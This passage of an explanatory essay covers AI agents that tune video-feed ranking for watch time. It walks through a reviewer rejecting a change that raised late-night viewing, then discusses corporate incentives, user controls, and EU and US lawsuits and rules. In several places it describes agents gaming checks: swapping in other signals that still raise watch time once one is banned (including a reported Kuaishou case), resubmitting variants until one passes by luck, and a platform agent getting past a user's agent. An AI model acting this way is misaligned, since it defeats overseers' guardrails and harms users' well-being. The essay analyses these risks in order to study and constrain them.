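The reviewer then checks what time of day the extra viewing happened. Users watch an average of 50 minutes a day, so a 0.8% rise adds 24 seconds. They normally watch five of those minutes after midnight, and a 3.1% rise in that viewing adds about nine seconds. Nearly 40% of the extra time therefore comes after midnight, when users normally do 10% of their viewing.

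The rise in "not interested" taps counts against an innocent explanation, such as the formula serving people who work late shifts particularly well, because taps should then have fallen or stayed level. The figure is a rate per 1,000 videos, so people aren't tapping more just because they are watching more. The rise might still be within the 1% limit, but the test hasn't shown that it is.

The flat survey result is the agent's best argument, but it isn't strong, because the interval includes a fall of 0.9 points, which is beyond the limit. As usual, the survey also misses regret felt the next morning and people who were too absorbed to answer.

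The reviewer rejects the change in its current form. Late-night viewing is clearly over its limit, the other two guardrails haven't been met, and the only established benefit is extra minutes that may be unwelcome. The company gives up a few weeks of slightly higher watch time by waiting, but launching the change might give people a habit that would be hard to undo.

The agent may submit a version that stops favouring long sessions after 10 p.m. The company gives it to one group of new users for eight weeks while another group gets the old feed, then gives both groups the old feed for two weeks. During the first eight weeks, it also pays 20,000 people in each group to say once a week whether they were glad of the previous day's viewing. If each person's weekly answers have a correlation of 0.3, the survey measures the difference between the groups to within about 0.6 percentage points. At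 an assumed 50 cents an answer, the survey costs $160,000, so the company can't run it for every change.

The reviewer will approve the new version if the test shows that late-night viewing and "not interested" taps are within their limits, the panel results rule out a fall of more than one point, and no late-night habit remains in the final two weeks. If the version fails, the agent may not keep submitting small variations until one passes, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The agent should record the original test in its journal as a rejection over possible harm to users. If it records only that watch time rose by 0.8%, later agents will try the idea again.

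Several signs should make a reviewer suspicious of any change, even one that passes every guardrail:

- Most of the extra viewing comes late at night or from a small group of users.
- Minutes per active user rise while the number of active users falls.
- Survey scores hold steady, but fewer people in the test group answer.
- A harmful effect is small but grows each week.
- The agent proposes a new metric, an exclusion or a longer test after seeing the results.
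- The gains from launched changes add up to much more than the difference between the holdout and everyone else.

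## Who decides the objective

The reviewer at the video app rejected the new formula mainly because late-night viewing rose by 3.1%, over the 1% limit. If an executive who needs more ad revenue this quarter raises that limit to 5%, the same increase would be allowed. A well-written objective can still favor the company over its users, so it matters who can change the objective and who can block a change.

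### Revenue, rivals and targets

In a lawsuit against Meta, US states argued that engagement gives the company more chances to show ads and more data for targeting them, according to a federal court's summary published by FindLaw. The states alleged that these incentives drive the design of Meta's recommendation algorithms.

Suppose ten million people use the video app each day, and it earns 10 cents in advertising for every hour they watch. The rejected formula added 24 seconds of viewing per person per day, which would bring in about $2.4 million a year, and the lost sleep doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

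Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that gives up viewing time may lose it to a rival. A teenager who reaches a time limit on Instagram could switch to TikTok. Some terms of Meta's August 2026 settlement with most US states therefore depend on what other platforms do. The default limit for users under 18 is two hours a day, but it drops to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). About 30% of the money also depends on rivals adopting comparable measures, according to National Law Review's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement*.

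Inside a company, these pressures become targets for product teams. TechDaily's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases, Paving the Way for More Lawsuits* describes internal documents in which Meta's leaders talked about prioritising teenagers' time. The documents also include a 2019 study based on interviews with 24 people whose use Meta had flagged as problematic, a label that applied to an estimated 12.5% of users. So a company can study a harm while its targets reward more use. Engineers with such a target may still refuse some methods, but an agent may have only the target and whatever limits someone wrote down.

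### When unhappy users leave

The usual argument for letting companies choose their own objectives is that badly served users will leave, revenue will fall, and the company will have to improve the feed. This sometimes happens. Facebook users whose feeds lost their quality terms were less active two years later, and Google showed fewer ads on mobile searches after it found that people who saw poor ads learned to stop clicking.

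In both cases, bad service eventually reduced something the company wanted. Habit can break that connection, since heavy use now leads to more use later. Network effects, which make a service more useful when more people are on it, can break it too. Most of the college students who wished social media didn't exist stayed because their friends were there. Switching to another app doesn't help much if that app's agent is also trying to raise watch time.

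Even when people are free to leave, the threat of their leaving protects them only from very bad service. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a visit is worth nothing by the time a user quits. Besbes and colleagues' model has a similar problem, even though its users face no temptation. If a popular item is worth 1, users of the most engaging feed choose one of its items about 84% of the time, which looks like success. Their average welfare is about 1.9, but a feed that also tried niche items could provide nearly 2.9. Users stay anyway because the feed is still better than the alternatives.

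Market pressure probably works best when users know what they came for. Someone who needs to fix a bicycle can tell at once that a lesson is useless and look for a better one elsewhere. Market pressure works much less well when someone is watching videos of car-park arguments with no particular goal in mind.

### What companies promise

Companies also promise to limit themselves, but their voluntary measures often don't change the features that mainly drive viewing time. The European Commission judged TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. Before the settlement, Meta's special accounts for teenagers had no option to turn off autoplay or the personalised feed, according to DT Next's *Here’s What Is Changing for Teens on Instagram and Facebook*.

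A company can also change the objective it has set. X publishes its ranking weights, so outsiders could see that the weight on "not interested" had changed within four months, but publishing the weights doesn't prevent X from changing that one back. Facebook announced its 2018 formula as a way to improve well-being, then ruled out fixes that would noticeably lower the formula's own metric.

A company's promise is more credible if someone outside the company can check it. Meta's settlement bans misleading statements about safety features and requires an independent auditor, who can take concerns to the states' attorneys general. The audits last five years, according to EPIC, a US privacy group. It is too early to tell how much difference they will make.

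The video app could voluntarily publish its objective and guardrail limits, record who changes them and why, and let an outsider compare that record with the agent's logs. The person who controls the limits shouldn't have a bonus that depends on watch time.

### What users can control

Another answer is to let users set the objective, but few of them use the controls they already have. EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict a person's interests. Only 0.2% of TikTok users choose this feed, according to a European Commission official quoted in Mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). The others might like the personalised feed, have trouble finding the alternative, or want better personalisation rather than none.

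Users can also try to steer a feed by choosing what to watch. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how far ahead a user has to plan to do this when the feed maximises engagement. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self determines how long the user stays. The feed infers each user's type from the items they start.

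Suppose car-park arguments hold a user for ten minutes and repair lessons for four, but she gets more out of the lessons. If she starts every lesson, the feed will earn more minutes by showing her arguments unless:

chance that she starts an argument × 10 < 4

She therefore has to turn down more than 60% of the arguments. That costs her something, because she enjoys them a little. In a simplified version of the model, an argument is worth 2 points to her and a lesson is worth 5, and the feed switches to lessons after she has sent it ten signals:

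| How she signals | Cost of ten signals | Gain on each later video | Videos she must plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the argument | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| Watches it, but makes an extra tap that costs her 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |

She loses 20 points by refusing ten arguments and recovers them only after seven lessons. If she thinks fewer than 17 videos ahead, she is better off watching the arguments, and the feed will keep showing them. Shirali proves that every type of user has a threshold like this. Users have to plan at least that far ahead to steer the feed instead of serving its objective. The threshold can be high, but even a small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click, can lower it considerably.

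This is a theoretical result, and it may overstate how much control people have. With autoplay, the next video starts before the user has had time to reflect. The extra tap also helps only if the feed acts on it. The European Commission argues that TikTok's "not interested" button may fail to change what people see because the algorithm prioritizes watch time, according to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*.

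Users could convey much more to the feed with plain-language instructions than with a tap. If a user writes "no arguments after ten", the app should treat this as a constraint rather than as another weighted term in the value formula.

Users could also let someone else rank their feeds. Bluesky, a social network, lets people choose feeds built by other users and organisations. Outsiders can also reorder a platform's feed without the company's help, as browser extensions did in the experiments on X and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Those extensions worked only on computers, and most people would need a reason to install one. A third party funded by advertising would also have the same incentives as the platform.

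An AI agent working for the user could do the planning that Shirali's model requires. It could turn down ten arguments in a row without the temptation a user might feel. The audit with 1,120 accounts on X showed that language models can already operate accounts, but those accounts belonged to invented characters. A real user would still have to tell the agent what they want, and the platform could block the user's agent or let its own agent learn how to get past it.

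### European law

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including serious harm to mental well-being, and offer a version of the feed that doesn't use profiling. Fines can reach 6% of global annual turnover.

The European Commission is using these duties against addictive design. In February 2026 it preliminarily found TikTok in breach over its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The Commission made a similar finding against Meta in July (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram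 dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

A further finding against TikTok, on 6 November, comes closest to regulating an objective. The Commission says the For You feed leads people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, even on subjects such as sadness and body image. ČT24 reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users say they want and to stop using watch time to choose recommendations. According to Mitk.am, an official told reporters that the Commission had never before directly addressed an engagement-based recommender. TikTok says the Commission has misrepresented how the platform works.

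All these findings are preliminary, and the companies can still contest them or offer changes. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission had received no offer that would let it close the case (Eunews, 2026). By early November it had not fined TikTok. The maximum fine would be about $11 billion if TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion in revenue it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

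The planned Digital Fairness Act could add rules under consumer law. The Commission's 2025 consultation on the act covered addictive design, but the European Parliament and member states would have to agree on the act's wording before it became binding. A ban on named features would constrain an agent much less than a general duty not to exploit users' lack of self-control.

### American courts and states

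In the United States, juries and state governments have moved faster. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn users. The plaintiff, a young woman known as K.G.M., said the platforms had addicted her as a child. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

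In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

The case was a bellwether, a trial that tests claims shared by thousands of other lawsuits. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Jones, 2026) reports that a second Los Angeles trial ended in settlements and that lawyers expect the next trials to begin in March 2027. The settlements leave open how another jury would rule.

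In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating state child-exploitation laws. A judge later ordered the company to pay another $567 million and change its apps. Meta said it would appeal that order (The Pulse of NH, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction case*, 2026). The state's separate $25 billion order against Meta in October concerned data privacy (The Straits Times, *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms*, 2026).

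The August settlement with the other states will probably affect more users than any of these verdicts. Besides the daily limit, it blocks under-18s from Instagram and Facebook between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block. Teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay and the personalised feed, and the apps will show them a prompt after 15 minutes of continuous use. A federal judge approved the deal on the day the parties announced it, according to Law360. Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

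Meta's payment of up to $17 billion is spread over ten years and averages less than 1% of its annual revenue at the 2026 rate, so the required changes may matter more than the money. Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) describes a slide shown at the trial, from a 2023 Instagram presentation, that read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." The designer who co-authored the presentation said he didn't remember writing that slide.

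Some states have also passed laws on feeds for minors. California's SB 976 restricts feeds that use a minor's personal data to choose what to show, unless a parent consents, and New York passed a similar law in 2024. Meta argued in a November 2025 complaint, published by Courthouse News (2025), that California's restrictions violate the First Amendment.

### Whether these rules would reach an agent

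An agent that can't use one method to raise watch time will look for another, so the effect of a rule depends on what it governs:

| Law or case | What it mainly governs | What an agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to reduce systemic risks | Outcomes, such as harm to mental health | Make many small changes between assessments |
| EU and state rules on personalised feeds | The data used for ranking | Choose videos that hold almost everyone |
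| The Commission's November demands on TikTok | The signals used for ranking | Use other signals that predict watch time |
| The K.G.M. verdict | Design features and the harm they contributed to | Change which videos people see |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Design features and total time, for minors | Make the permitted two hours more gripping |

The Commission's demand that TikTok drop watch time could fail if the company removes watch time from the ranking formula but still lets its agent keep changes that raise it in A/B tests. The agent would then find formulas built from shares, saves or replays that produce the same result. Kuaishou's agent did something similar when it rewarded what people do after a video and kept the version that raised watch time. To prevent this, a regulator would have to examine the metrics used to decide which changes launch, as well as those in the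 formula.

The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks should cover harm that an agent causes by a new method, because the duty concerns the harm, not the method. But the company has to notice the harm first. The law requires it to assess these risks at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. An agent that tests 100 changes a week will test more than 5,000 between yearly assessments, and few of them will look critical on their own.

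The K.G.M. verdict is harder to apply. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that the judge told jurors to disregard the content K.G.M. had seen, because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects companies from liability for what other people post. The lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The verdict's reasoning might therefore not cover an agent that leaves those features unchanged but fills a teenager's feed with videos of car-park arguments. If the agent made the videos, Section 230 might not protect the company, since nobody else posted them, but the jury didn't have to consider that.

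Negligence law can still adapt to new methods, because the test is whether a company took reasonable care. A company that let an agent choose its feed's design would probably struggle to argue that nobody was responsible. The agent's journal could also be used as evidence. If it records that late-night viewing by teenagers passed the limit and that an executive raised the limit so the change could launch, a jury could decide whether the company took reasonable care without understanding the ranking formula.
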